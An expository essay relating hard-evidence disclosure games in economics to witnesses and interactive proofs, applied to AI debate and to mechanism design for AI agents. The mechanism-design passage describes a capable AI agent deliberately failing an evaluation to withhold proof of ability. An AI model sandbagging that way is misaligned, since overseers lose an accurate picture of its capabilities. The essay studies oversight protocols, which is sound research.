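# Hard evidence in disclosure games and checkable witnesses in interactive proofs

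## Two models of a message that can be checked

A disclosure game is a model in economics in which someone with private information chooses which true facts to show to someone else, who then has to act. An interactive proof is a protocol in which a powerful but untrusted party tries to convince a weaker one that a statement is true. It comes from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by how much time and memory they take to solve. Economists worked out disclosure games around 1980, computer scientists introduced interactive proofs in 1985, and the two literatures have developed largely separately.

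In both disclosure games and interactive proofs, one party knows more than the party who must decide, and also cares about the outcome. A job candidate knows how good she is and wants the job, so the employer can't just take her word for it. Both models address this with a kind of message that the decider can rely on without trusting the sender. Since 2018, AI safety researchers have tried to adapt interactive proofs to supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Their work is a reason to ask whether what economists have learned about hard evidence also holds for checkable witnesses.

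### Hard evidence

In the economic models, an informed sender communicates with a receiver, who makes the decision. The sender's private information is called the sender's type, written t, though some authors call it the state of the world. The weakest kind of message is cheap talk, which the sender can send whatever the truth is, and sending it does not itself lower the sender's payoff. Titova and Zhang (2025), in *Persuasion with Verifiable Information*, describe cheap talk as a setting where the sender has the same set of messages in every state.

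Cheap talk can be informative, but only when different types of sender want different things. A diner who mentions a nut allergy is believable because a diner without one has no reason to bring it up. But if every candidate wants a job, they will all say whatever gets it, and the employer learns nothing from what they say.

Hard evidence is a message that a sender can send only if what it shows is true, regardless of what anyone wants. Lipman (2023), in *Hotelling Lectures*, writes M(t) for the set of messages that type t can send. The evidence structure is the rule that gives this set for every type. A receiver who sees the message m knows that the sender is one of the types that can send m.

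Lipman's example is a piano. Type p can play and type n cannot. Let c be the message of playing a piece, and r a message that takes no playing at all. Then:

- M(p) = {c, r}
- M(n) = {r}

Only type p can send c, so playing proves that the sender can play. Type n can't prove the opposite, because a pianist could also do anything she does at the keyboard, including hitting wrong notes. An employer who hears no music may still conclude that the candidate cannot play, since a pianist who wanted the job would have played. In the full version of this reasoning, which economists call unravelling, every type ends up revealed because the receiver treats silence as bad news. Unlike the proof by playing, this inference depends on a guess about the candidate's motives.

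Lipman also gives an equivalent description, in which a piece of evidence is the set of types it leaves open. Playing leaves open only {p}, while r leaves open {n, p} and so proves nothing. For the description to be coherent, the set must contain the sender's real type, and if one type can prove that the truth lies in some set, every other type in that set must be able to prove it too.

Titova and Zhang build their model on sets of this kind. Their sender may send any set of states that includes the true one, so a seller whose product has quality 7 can show that its quality is between 5 and 10, or that it is exactly 7, but not that it is at least 9. Lipman calls this assumption, that a sender can prove any true fact, complete provability. The piano example violates it, because "I cannot play" is a true fact that nobody can prove. How much a sender can prove is a modeling choice that varies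 between papers.

The receiver does no work to check the message in these definitions. When she hears the piano, she knows that the sender can play it. The definitions include no procedure for telling a real performance from a recording, and they leave no chance that she is mistaken.

### Witnesses and interactive proofs

In complexity theory, a prover tries to convince a verifier, who must decide whether to accept a statement. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, require that the verifier accept the statement if it is valid and, if it is not, reject it with high probability. These requirements are usually called completeness and soundness. Completeness assumes that the prover follows the protocol, while soundness must hold whatever the prover does.

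The simplest proof is a single message, called a witness. It is a string w that an efficient check V(x, w) accepts only if some statement about x is true. One such statement is that 8051 is composite, meaning that it is the product of two smaller whole numbers. In *A Tale of Two Sieves*, the mathematician Carl Pomerance recalls being asked to factor 8051 in a contest as a student. He looked for a clever method, turned to trial division too late, and missed the problem. The clever method was to write 8051 as 90² − 7², which equals (90 − 7)(90 + 7), or 83 × 97.

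Finding the factors took an idea or a lot of dividing, but checking them takes one multiplication. Here x is 8051, w is the pair (83, 97), and V accepts if both numbers are greater than 1 and their product is x. Completeness holds because every composite number has such a pair, and soundness holds because no prime does. Like the candidate who cannot play, a prover who wants to pass off the prime 8053 as composite has no message that will work, however great the prover's skill or incentive.

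In a general interactive proof, the verifier can also ask questions over several rounds and toss coins to choose them. *Short Quantum Games* gives the standard definition, which goes back to work in 1985 by Babai and by Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff. The prover has unlimited computing power and always tries to make the verifier accept. The verifier has only polynomial time, so its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length.

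A verifier that tosses coins has a small probability of accepting a false statement, called the soundness error. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) points out that a protocol with no soundness error can establish only statements in NP, the class of statements with witnesses that an efficient verifier can check. To check statements outside NP, a verifier must therefore accept some risk of error. The economists' hard evidence never misleads, so in this respect it looks more like a witness than like the longer conversations that complexity theorists study.

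### AI debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a way for people to judge answers that they could not have checked unaided. Two AI systems each answer a question, and the case that matters is when their answers conflict. The systems then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them wins, so the game is zero-sum. In the paper's example, the question is where to go on holiday, and Alice says Alaska while Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until one side sees no further reply that would change the judge's mind. The judge must be able to settle the small claim on which the argument ends, but she doesn't need to know everything about Alaska and Bali.

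Irving and colleagues base the scheme on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which they treat as an empirical question whose answer may vary by setting. Chen and colleagues object that debate needs two equally capable systems, one of them truthful, and that this may not be realistic.

The link with proofs comes from replacing the human judge with an efficient computer program. If the program only checks a witness, it can settle questions in NP. Irving and colleagues show that it can settle any question in PSPACE if it judges a debate between perfect players, where the number of turns may grow polynomially with the length of the question. PSPACE contains every question a computer could answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it took.

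A later form of debate reduced what the judge has to do. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) prove that, under suitable assumptions, a constant number of human judgements is enough to verify the result of a polynomial-time computation that itself draws on human judgement. The debaters must be able to write out their reasoning in a form that a patient human could check. In the basic version of their protocol, one debater writes out every step and the other names a single step for the judge to check.

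Irving and colleagues come very close to the economists' definition in one remark. Some questions involve more material than any judge can read, such as the whole internet, so they let the debaters reveal small parts of it. Debate then works only if the debaters cannot fake what they reveal. For example, they cannot usefully argue over whether a coin landed heads if nobody ever shows the coin. Economists would call a revealed coin hard evidence.

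### The proposed correspondence

The definitions suggest a simple dictionary.

| Disclosure game | Proof system | What they have in common |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Prover | Knows more, or can compute more, and wants a favourable decision |
| Receiver | Verifier | Has to decide |
| Hard evidence (playing the piano) | Witness (83 and 97) | Convinces only if the claim is true |
| Evidence structure M(t) | Checking rule V(x, w) | Determines which messages prove what |

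This pairing is an inference from the two sets of definitions, not a published result. The similar incentives in the two models also support it. In the basic game that Lipman describes, the sender's payoff depends on what the receiver does and not on the sender's type. Similarly, the prover in an interactive proof wants acceptance whether or not the statement is true. Plain assertion is therefore useless in both cases, and only a message that a liar cannot match will help.

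Whether the dictionary holds depends on what each model assumes can be checked, and by whom. The two examples already differ on this. Hard evidence gives the receiver a fact that she had no other way to get, while a witness spares the verifier some work. An employer could study a candidate's application for a year and still not know whether she can play. The verifier, however, has the number 8051 from the start and needs only a little time to show that it is composite, since trying the first 23 primes as divisors turns up 83. Even for much larger numbers, a fast test tells primes from composites without a prover's help.

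AI debate could fit either model. The theory treats it like the number. In *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026), the prover, the opponent and the verifier all know the input and can query the same oracle, a source of answers whose workings they cannot see. Chen and colleagues use an oracle to represent human judgement or a database such as the web. But an AI system may report on a file the judge has never seen or an experiment the system ran alone, and the judge is then closer to the employer waiting for someone to play.

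### Who has compared the two

The most direct invitation to compare the two models is in the research agenda of the Alignment Project, a fund for research on AI alignment. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, is among the fund's backers and puts its size at more than £27 million. The agenda includes the institute's *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, which has a part on information design, the study of who should learn what and when. That part lists verifiable disclosure, along with cheap talk, persuasion and delegation, as an area likely to yield useful insights. One of the open problems is how an AI system's best choice of what to reveal interacts with debate protocols, and under what assumptions those protocols fail. The agenda gives no answer. It covers debate protocols and prover–verifier games in a separate part, *Computational Complexity Theory*, which does not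 mention disclosure games.

The Alignment Project also funded work that applies the idea of hard evidence to AI agents. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) studies a designer who knows neither what an AI agent wants nor what it can do. As in the piano example, a capable agent can fail an evaluation on purpose, but an incapable one cannot pass it, so an agent can withhold a certificate of ability but cannot fabricate one.

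The certificate's value depends on how ability and bias are related across agents. In a simplified case, Bergemann and colleagues find that if more capable agents are less biased, the designer does as well as if she knew both ability and bias. If more capable agents are more biased, asking for evidence doesn't help, and the designer can do no better than offer every agent the same set of permitted actions. This work takes its notion of evidence from mechanism design, the branch of economics concerned with designing rules for self-interested agents, and does not draw on proof systems.

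*Algorithmic Persuasion with Evidence* (Hoefer, Manurangsi and Psomas, 2020) had already applied complexity theory to hard evidence, but to the problem of computing good strategies. It represents the evidence structure as a graph that links each state to the signals a sender may send in it. If neither side can commit in advance, a computer can find an equilibrium in polynomial time. If the sender can commit to a plan for showing evidence, finding even a roughly optimal plan can be intractable, unless P = NP. The difficulty is entirely in planning, because the receiver can read a signal without effort, as in Lipman's lectures. The verifier's problem of checking with limited resources therefore never arises.

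In AI research, the work that comes closest to connecting the two models is Kovařík and Carey's *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019). Their model represents the world as a long list of features. Debaters take turns stating the value of one feature each, and the judge can verify one feature per debate. Debaters could in principle lie about a value, but Kovařík and Carey set that possibility aside because the opponent could point out the lie and the judge could test it and punish it. Every statement in the model is therefore true, and a debater chooses only which features to bring up. This is effectively a disclosure game, except that the threat of a check rules out lies, whereas the economic models assume an evidence structure that rules them out. Their review of earlier work covers argumentation theory and zero-sum games, but not the economics of disclosure.

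## Translating evidence into witnesses and back

The pairing of hard evidence with witnesses is only a dictionary until someone says exactly what a message proves. In Lipman's notation, a message m proves the event

{t : m ∈ M(t)},

which is the set of all types that could have sent it. Glazer and Rubinstein (2006), in *A study in the pragmatics of persuasion*, use the same definition with other letters. For them, making a statement means presenting proof that the true state is one of those in which the speaker could have made it.

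One can also start from the events. Let E(t) be the collection of events that type t can prove. Lipman's two conditions are then truth (every event in E(t) contains t) and consistency (if some type can prove E, every type in E can). Suppose consistency failed, so that the pianist p could prove {n, p} but the non-pianist n could not. A receiver who saw this proof would know that the sender was p, so the message should be described as proving {p}, not {n, p}.

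The two descriptions are equivalent. If we start from M and name each message after the event it proves, truth holds because t can send m only if t belongs to that event, and consistency holds because every type in the event can send m. Conversely, if we start from events that satisfy both conditions and let each type's messages be the events it can prove, the message E proves exactly E, because by truth only types in E can send it and by consistency all of them can. *Direct Implementation with Evidence* (2021) therefore loses no generality by naming each piece of evidence after the states in which it is available.

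If each message is labeled by the event it proves, messages that prove the same event become indistinguishable. This doesn't hurt the listener in Glazer and Rubinstein's model, because she can do equally well if she ignores all but one of the statements that prove the same event. It would matter for a verifier with little time, since one witness for a claim may be far longer than another.

### Building one from the other

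Take a check V(x, w), and let L be the set of inputs x for which the claim is true, such as the composite numbers. To turn the check into an evidence structure, treat the input x as the sender's type and let

M(x) = {w : V(x, w) accepts} ∪ {silence}.

If x is not in L, soundness leaves the sender no message except silence, so every other message proves an event contained in L. Completeness gives her at least one such message whenever x is in L.

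A prover who holds the prime 8053 can still send "83, 97", although the string will fail the check. M(x) can leave this string out because a verifier who rejects a string learns no more than she would from silence. But she can reject it only because she has x and can run V on it.

In the other direction, start with a finite evidence structure and a claim of the form "my type is in A". Define a check as follows:

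V(t, m) accepts if m is in M(t) and every type that can send m is in A.

Soundness follows because t is one of the types that can send m. Completeness holds if each type in A can send a message whose event lies inside A, or equivalently, if A is a union of provable events. In the piano example, "I can play" meets this condition, but "I cannot play" does not, because the only event that n can prove also contains p.

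Both constructions are inferences from the definitions, not published results, and the second exposes two gaps. First, a finite table has no growing inputs, so every check on it counts as efficient, and the economic model has no notion of a proof that is too long to read. Second, V takes t as an input, but the receiver in a disclosure game doesn't have t, so she can't run the check herself. In the piano example, the candidate's own ability determines whether she can produce the message by playing.

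### Proving a yes and proving a no

Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff point out in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems* (1985) that NP emphasizes yes-instances. The prover must be able to prove the claim if it is true, but the definition requires no proof that a false claim is false.

*Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity about the P versus NP problem, uses the example of whether Facebook has 300 users who are all friends with one another. Finding such a group seems to require an impractically long search, but checking a list of 300 names is easy because it has only 44,850 pairs. If no such group exists, the prover has no list to send, and nobody knows a kind of short proof that would show this for every network and every size of group.

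This has the same one-sided form as the piano example. It is even closer to another of Lipman's examples, in which a type can prove any true lower bound on t and nothing else. Someone with $20 can prove that she has at least $10 by showing $10, but she can't prove that she isn't hiding more. Similarly, a list of 300 mutual friends proves that the largest such group has at least 300 members, but doesn't show whether a group of 301 exists.

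The non-pianist has no proof because the modeller defined M that way. In the Facebook case, by contrast, the record of a search through every possible group would prove a no-answer, but it is not known whether a short proof also exists. If P equalled NP, the verifier could work out the answer alone, without a proof. Proving that some no-answers lack short proofs would therefore also prove that P ≠ NP, which was still unproved when Computational Complexity published its post on December 3, 2026.

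An interactive proof can sometimes establish a negative answer while revealing less than a written proof. Goldwasser and colleagues illustrate this with squares in modular arithmetic. A number x is a square modulo m if some whole number's square leaves the same remainder as x when divided by m. Showing such a whole number proves that x is a square. In 1985, every known written proof that x is not a square revealed the prime factors of m. In the interactive version, the verifier secretly picks a random number r and tosses a coin to decide whether to send r² or x·r², as a remainder modulo m. The prover must say which one the verifier sent.

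If x is not a square, then r² is a square and x·r² is not, so a prover with unlimited computing power can always tell them apart. If x is a square, both are random squares, and he can only guess. The probability that he guesses right on all n tosses is 1/2ⁿ.

The verifier builds her questions from x, but an employer has nothing similar to work with. Whatever the employer asks, a pianist could respond just as a candidate who can't play would.

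### Missing facts and missing computation

The employer lacks a fact, while the verifier lacks only computation. That difference is the first real loss in the translation.

Goldwasser and colleagues made nearly this distinction in 1985, though without mentioning disclosure games. In the older theories of knowledge that they describe, all participants have unlimited computing power and know every logical consequence of what they know. They differ in what they know because only a few of them saw some event, such as a coin toss. In the theory that Goldwasser and colleagues proposed instead, people have limited computing power and study an object that everyone can see.

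Goldreich and Petrank (1997), in *Quantifying Knowledge Complexity*, use two examples to distinguish gaining information from gaining computing ability, assuming that factoring large numbers is infeasible. In the first, Alice sends Bob a random string of n bits. Bob gains n bits of information in the information-theoretic sense, but no computing ability, because he could have produced such a string himself. In the second, she sends him the prime factors of a number they both have. The number determines its factors, so he gains no information, but he can now do computations that were infeasible for him before, such as extracting square roots modulo that number.

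If Alice's random string were the result of a lottery that only she had watched, Bob might care a great deal about which string it was, and he could not learn it by tossing his own coins. A witness, by contrast, is useless to someone who needs no help with computation. If a receiver knows x and everything that follows logically from x, she assigns probability 1 to "8051 is composite" before anyone speaks, and the pair (83, 97) changes none of her beliefs. In the evidence structure built from V, x is the only type she considers possible both before and after the message.

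The translation therefore preserves which messages prove which claims, but a message that is very valuable in one model may have no value in the other.

### Certificates, where the input is hidden

In one part of complexity theory, the verifier does lack facts. Let f be a function of n input bits. The verifier cannot see the bits, but she can look up any one of them with a single query. A certificate is a set of input bits whose values determine the value of f, whatever the remaining bits are. The certificate complexity of f at a given input is the size of the smallest certificate for that input, and the certificate complexity of f is the maximum over all inputs.

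The function OR equals 1 if at least one of its n input bits is 1, so any single 1 bit is a certificate that OR equals 1. On the input 0010, for example, the third bit is enough, because OR equals 1 whatever the other bits are. On 0000, if a prover points out only three bits, the fourth could still be a 1, which would change the answer, so a certificate needs all four. By the same argument, certifying that OR equals 0 takes all n bits for any n.

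This fits the economists' definition exactly. The type is the whole string, and a message shows some of its bits, which proves the event containing every string that agrees with them. A certificate is then a provable event on which f has only one value. Because the bits are hidden, even a receiver with unlimited computing power learns something from a certificate. She has to look at each bit to check it, so a shorter proof is better for her, as it is for a verifier.

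Not every evidence structure has this form. Glazer and Rubinstein call a structure "vectoric" if the state is a list of components and the speaker can reveal the value of any one of them. They consider whether every persuasion problem could be rewritten this way by adding, for each statement, a component that records whether the speaker can make it. The rewriting fails because it would also let the speaker reveal a "no", proving that she can't make a statement. In the piano example, the non-pianist could then prove that she can't play, which no number of wrong notes actually proves. Certificates therefore model evidence that the speaker can reveal whether it is a yes or a no, as when a prover certifies that OR equals 0 by revealing all n bits.

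Certificate complexity also doesn't measure how fragile a claim is. Suppose that 99 published papers vote on a question and the majority decides. Certifying a yes takes 50 supporting papers, whether exactly 50 support it or 66 do. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) uses fractional block sensitivity, which separates these cases. Each bit, here one paper's vote, gets a weight of zero or more, and every set of bits whose flipping would change the answer must have a total weight of at least 1. Fractional block sensitivity is the smallest total weight across all the bits that meets this condition.

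If exactly 50 papers support the claim, flipping any one of them changes the result, so each needs a weight of 1 and the total is 50. If 66 support it, at least 17 of them must be wrong before the majority changes, so a weight of 1/17 on each is enough and the total is a little under 4. For OR on all zeros, the total is n, because a single hidden 1 would change the answer. Proving an absence is therefore hard for a sender by either measure.

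### Why nobody can fake the message

All of these models need messages that a liar cannot match, but they differ in why he cannot match them and in what would have to go wrong for him to succeed.

Disclosure models in economics assume that a person of type t can send only the messages in M(t). The assumption fails when M(t) doesn't match what people can actually send, for instance when a candidate auditioning behind a curtain can play a recording instead of performing. Some models relax the assumption. In its review of earlier work, *Verifiably Truthful Mechanisms* (2014) distinguishes partial verification from probabilistic verification. Under partial verification, a worker may be able to claim to be slower than he is, but not faster. Under probabilistic verification, he can tell any lie, and the chance of catching him depends on his true type and the type he reports.

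Probabilistic verification is this literature's closest counterpart to soundness error, but its guarantee is weaker. A proof system needs one small bound on the probability of accepting any false statement, whatever the prover's strategy, whereas under probabilistic verification some lies may be much less likely to be caught than others. Other models make faking possible but costly, as with the moderate misreporting costs in *Score-based mechanisms* (2024), so a sender might still fake evidence if the reward is large enough.

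A witness is safe because logic rules out a valid one for a false statement. For example, 8053 is prime, so no amount of money or computing power will produce two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to it. The check can still fail if the program has a bug or tests a different statement from the one the verifier had in mind. De Moura (2026), in *Lean*, describes how the proof assistant Lean guards against bugs by relying on a small trusted core and allowing other programs to recheck its proofs independently.

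Lean's largest recent test was the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the zeros of the zeta function. Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic proved it with the company's model Claude in November 2026. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean code and has passed several independent checks. A bug could now matter only if all of those checks had missed it. Rechecking doesn't protect against a badly stated theorem, though, so people still have to read the statement.

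The remaining reason is computational hardness. Brassard and Crépeau (1990), in *Sorting out zero-knowledge*, call a protocol an argument, as opposed to a proof, if the verifier's confidence rests on an assumption, usually that some problem is too hard for the prover. In one of their protocols, a prover with a very efficient factoring algorithm could convince the verifier of a false statement. Messages that would fool her exist, so her protection, called computational soundness, depends on nobody being able to find them in time.

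In another argument that Brassard and Crépeau discuss, the prover can cheat only by breaking the assumption while the protocol is still running, so an algorithm that needed months on a supercomputer would not help her. Digital signatures, which are strings that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can feasibly produce, lack this protection because a forger can work for as long as people trust the key.

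Confidence in a hardness assumption can also be misplaced. Aaronson (2026), in *More podcasts, conversations, talks*, reports that an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026. The hypothesis held that solving 3SAT, a standard NP problem about logical formulas, takes time exponential in the number of variables n. The new algorithm takes roughly exp(n/√log n) steps, which is still far too slow to forge a signature, but many theorists had built results on the hypothesis.

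When evidence relies on hardness, what a sender can show, M(t), depends on her computing power and the year as well as on the truth. Unlike a plain witness, a signature can convey a fact to someone who never saw it. If a conservatory signs a diploma, an employer can check the signature without hearing the graduate play. The signature itself proves that someone with the conservatory's key signed the diploma. How much reason it gives the employer to believe that the graduate can play depends on the conservatory's honesty and on how well it guards the key.

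### Showing all of it at once

So far each sender has sent a single message. Lipman points out that this is harmless if the model counts every bundle of evidence that a type could show as one message. Normality is the further assumption that all of a type's evidence fits into one bundle. Formally, a type t must be able to prove the intersection of all the events that t can prove. *Direct Implementation with Evidence* calls this intersection the agent's tightest evidence and treats normality as an idealization in which time and other limits don't matter. *Implementation with Uncertain Evidence* (2022) imposes the same requirement by letting each agent submit any part of her evidence, including all of it.

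Lipman's example of a failure of normality has four types: n can't play the piano, c plays only classical music, b plays only blues, and a plays both. There is time for only one piece. Type a can prove {c, a} by playing classical or {b, a} by playing blues. Playing both would prove {a}, but she doesn't have time, so she can't prove that she is type a. Normality would hold if there were time for two pieces.

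Without normality, asking for honest reports may no longer be the best approach. *Score-based mechanisms* explains that under normality and related conditions, if one type can imitate a second, it can also imitate any type the second can imitate. Green and Laffont first showed in 1986 that asking for honest reports can fail to be best when evidence is partial, and gave a condition that prevents this.

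Zhang, Cheng and Conitzer (2021) illustrate this problem in *Automated Mechanism Design for Classification with Partial Verification*, using three types called low, middle and high. Each can pass for the type just above it, but low can't pass for high. A university wants to admit only middle and high. If it admits everyone who reports "middle", low gets in by exaggerating. If it admits only those who report "high", middle gets in by exaggerating and low is kept out, so the university gets what it wants only by relying on middle to lie. Zhang and colleagues prove that when the ability to pass for another type isn't transitive, as here, finding the best rule is NP-hard in general, even with two outcomes and agents who all want the same one.

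The counterpart of normality in a proof system depends on how much the verifier can read, though this comparison again goes beyond the published work. If two claims each have a short proof, so does their conjunction, because the prover can send both witnesses and the sum of two polynomial lengths is still polynomial. A verifier who will look at only k bits of a hidden n-bit input is like the employer with time for one piece of evidence. If the input is all zeros, the prover can show that any particular bit is 0, but he can't show that they all are when k is less than n. Economists study similar limits, as in Glazer and Rubinstein's example of a speaker who can present only two of five facts.

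The same failure helps explain why it is hard to prove a "no" answer to an NP problem. Suppose a network of 1,000 users contains no group of 300 mutual friends. For any particular group of 300, a short message naming two members who are not friends shows that the group doesn't qualify. Together, these messages would prove that no group qualifies, but there are more than 10²⁶³ groups, far too many to check one by one. A single missing friendship rules out many groups at once, so a much shorter proof might exist, and no one has shown otherwise.

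A machine can also check proofs that are too long for a person to read. Romero reports that Alpöge's attempt at a human-readable version of the Riemann proof ran past 250,000 pages. At a page a minute, reading it would take more than 4,000 hours, or about two years of full-time work. A mathematician could read a few hundred pages in an afternoon, but what she learned would depend on who had picked them.

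## What the receiver can infer from silence and selection

A receiver who knows that the sender chose which evidence to show can often conclude more than the evidence proves, by considering why the sender showed only that evidence or stayed silent. A verifier running a check V(x, w) does not take the prover's reasons into account.

### How silence becomes bad news

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, considers a monopolist who sells apples in closed boxes and may not lie but may say as little as he likes. Buyers can tell from a box's size that it holds between 0 and 100 apples, and they know that the seller knows the number. The seller can print the exact number on the box, print a lower bound, or leave the label blank.

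If the label reads "at least six", a buyer should conclude that the box holds exactly six apples. If it held seven, the seller could have printed "at least seven" and charged more. By the same reasoning, a buyer should conclude from a blank label that the box is empty. A seller who knows that buyers think this way does best to print the true number.

This happens even if buyers aren't suspicious at first. Suppose every number from 0 to 100 is equally likely, all the labels are blank, and buyers pay for the average of 50 apples. Every seller with more than 50 then gains by printing the number. Once they do, the blank boxes hold 25 apples on average, so sellers with more than 25 print theirs too. The average falls to 12.5, then to about 6, and this process, called unravelling, continues until only the empty boxes are blank. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, similarly concluded that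 buyers expect anything a salesman withholds to be unfavourable to his product.

In Lipman's general version, the receiver picks a number a, her payoff is −(a − t)², where t is the sender's type, and the sender's payoff is a. Her best choice is her expectation of t, so the sender wants that expectation to be as high as possible. If the sender can prove his type exactly, whatever it is, every equilibrium reveals every type, even when his only alternative to full proof is silence. The receiver's sceptical inference supports this outcome, because she believes the sender is the lowest type consistent with whatever he shows.

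The argument assumes that the sender gains from every improvement in the receiver's opinion and that the receiver knows the sender has the evidence. It also assumes that showing and understanding the evidence takes no money or effort. This assumption fails in Grossman's example of a doctor's contribution to the study of ulcers, which a patient might need four years of medical school to follow. Complexity theorists study obstacles of this kind, but Grossman sets them aside. Finally, the receiver must actually draw the inference, which laboratory experiments can test.

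### Rejecting unless there is a witness

A verifier who rejects whenever she sees no valid witness acts like a sceptical receiver, but for a different reason. She is following a rule that is part of the protocol and that the prover knows before he says anything, so she doesn't need to consider why a prover might fail to send a witness.

A receiver in a disclosure game must choose her best response given her beliefs. If some types stay silent in equilibrium, Bayes' rule determines what she believes about a silent sender. She can assume the worst about a sender only after a message that no type sends in equilibrium.

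In Lipman's accept-or-reject game, the sender cares only about getting the receiver to accept. Accepting type t gives the receiver t − t̂, where t̂ might be a fixed price, and rejecting gives her 0. For example, suppose a product's quality is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 10, the price is 5, and the seller can prove any true fact about the quality.

In one equilibrium, the buyer is sceptical and buys only if the seller proves that the quality is at least 5. Her average gain is 1.5, counting the sellers she turns away as zero. In another equilibrium, no seller proves anything and the buyer always buys. This is her best response because the average quality of 5.5 is above the price, and she gains 0.5 on average. A seller of quality 10 could prove it, but he already makes the sale at a fixed price, so unravelling never starts. The buyer would be wrong to treat silence as a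 sign of low quality in this equilibrium, because sellers of every quality are silent.

If the price is 7, a buyer who learns nothing will refuse, so a sale requires some proof. In one equilibrium, every seller of quality 4 or more proves only that his quality is at least 4. The average quality in that group is exactly 7, so the buyer is willing to buy but gains nothing on average. The sellers take the whole benefit, even though everything they prove is true and checkable. If the buyer insisted on proof of at least 7, she would gain 0.6 on average.

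A verifier whose program rejects silence never ends up in the worse equilibrium, because a prover with a witness has to send it to be accepted. This suggests that verifiers correspond only to receivers with what economists call commitment, the ability to bind themselves to a response before the sender speaks.

### When commitment is worth something

Commitment can't hurt a receiver, since she could commit to whatever she would have done anyway. In an example from Lipman's lectures, it accounts for almost all of her payoff. The sender's type is a number from 1 to 1000. Type 1000 has no evidence and is twice as likely as any other type, while each of the others can prove its type. The receiver names a number, and the sender wants that number to be as high as possible. The receiver gets a payoff of 1 if she names the true type and 0 otherwise.

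Without commitment, the receiver's best response to silence is always to answer 1000, because 1000 is the most likely silent type. Knowing this, every sender keeps quiet, and she is right with probability 2/1001. If she commits to answering 0 to silence, every sender with evidence shows it, and she is right with probability 999/1001. Under this rule, which is a verifier's rule, she is always wrong about type 1000, who has a true claim but no witness for it.

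Suppose instead that the receiver's loss is the square of her error. In equilibrium, types 1 to 61 and type 1000 stay silent, and she answers silence with the group's average, 61.76. Type 62 does better by showing its evidence. Committing to answer silence with 0 would make the 61 low types reveal themselves, but it would worsen her answer for type 1000 and raise her average squared error from about 1,835 to 1,998. Lipman states that no other commitment helps either.

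Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2019), in *Mechanisms with Evidence*, explain why by looking at a group of types that the receiver can't tell apart in equilibrium. She would like to treat the better types more generously, and they would like that too. Since they haven't separated themselves, they must lack the evidence to do so, and no promise from her can create it. The worse types may be hiding evidence, but she would have to reward them for showing it, and she wants it only to treat them less generously.

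Hart, Kremer and Perry (2016), in *Evidence Games*, give the example of a dean who wants to pay a professor what he is worth. With probability 50% the professor has no evidence and is worth 60. With probability 25% he can prove good news and is worth 90, and with probability 25% he can prove bad news and is worth 30. In equilibrium he shows good news and hides bad news, so the dean pays 90 for good news and 50 for silence, which is the average worth of a professor who shows nothing. To get him to reveal bad news, she would have to pay at least as much for it as for silence, even though a professor with bad news is worth less.

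Some equilibria are worse than commitment. In a variant, 20% of professors have only good news and are worth 102, while 5% have both good and bad news and are worth 42. These two groups are still worth 90 on average, but the game now also has an equilibrium in which nobody shows anything and the dean pays everyone 60. If a professor did show good news, the dean would assume that he was also hiding bad news and would pay him 42. Her scepticism about the evidence prevents disclosure, and she can't be equally sceptical about silence because everyone is silent, so Bayes' rule sets her estimate at the overall average of 60.

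Hart and colleagues rule out this equilibrium with two further assumptions. A sender who would get the same reward for telling the whole truth as for withholding some of it tells the whole truth, and a receiver takes an unexpected disclosure at face value. They call these equilibria truth-leaning and prove that, in their model, all of them give the same outcome as the receiver's best commitment. Their receiver chooses from a continuous range of rewards, but Jiang (2020) shows in *Equilibrium Refinement in Finite Evidence Games* that a truth-leaning equilibrium may not exist if the receiver has only finitely many actions. The result therefore does not carry over directly to a receiver who can only accept or reject.

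Glazer and Rubinstein had already proved a weaker result for accept-or-reject problems. If there are finitely many states, any rule that minimises the listener's errors under commitment is also her strategy in some equilibrium without commitment. Their example is a television producer who wants a guest with real convictions. The candidate is a hawk (probability 0.2), a dove (0.2), a pretender who can talk like either (0.3), or an ignorant person who can only stay silent (0.3).

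If the producer reads statements literally, a dovish statement could come from a real dove, with probability 0.2, or a pretender, with probability 0.3, so she turns the speaker away. She treats hawkish statements the same way, and her probability of error is 0.4. Inviting anyone who expresses a view lowers it to 0.3, since she is then wrong only about pretenders. She can keep to this rule without commitment if pretenders split evenly between the two poses, because a dovish speaker is then a real dove with probability 0.2/(0.2 + 0.15), or 4/7. If all pretenders posed as doves, she would do better to turn dovish speakers away.

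Lipman explains why some way of splitting the pretenders always works. With only two actions, all of a sender's best responses give him the same chance of acceptance, so the receiver's payoff under her best rule doesn't depend on which one he uses. Hancart (2025), in *The (No) Value of Commitment*, shows more generally that commitment doesn't help the receiver if the sender has finitely many strategies and small changes to her best rule never make her payoff jump. Hancart also constructs a game with two types and three actions in which commitment helps, because the types rank lotteries over the actions differently.

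Hart and colleagues apply their result to criminal courts. In the United States, a judge or jury may not hold a defendant's silence against him, so they are committed to ignoring the sceptical inference. Hart and colleagues argue that courts should allow this inference, since the best commitment in their model uses the same inferences as the equilibrium. The defendant in their model wants only a lighter sentence and stays silent only when that helps him get one. The argument is much weaker for defendants who stay silent out of fear or on bad advice.

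### Senders who may have nothing to show

Silence is harder to read when an honest sender might have no evidence. In a model from 1985 by the accounting researcher Ronald Dye, which Lipman presents, the sender can prove his value v with probability q and otherwise can prove nothing. Let v* be the value that the receiver infers from silence. A sender with evidence shows it only if v is greater than v*, so v* must satisfy

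v* = E[v | no evidence, or v ≤ v*].

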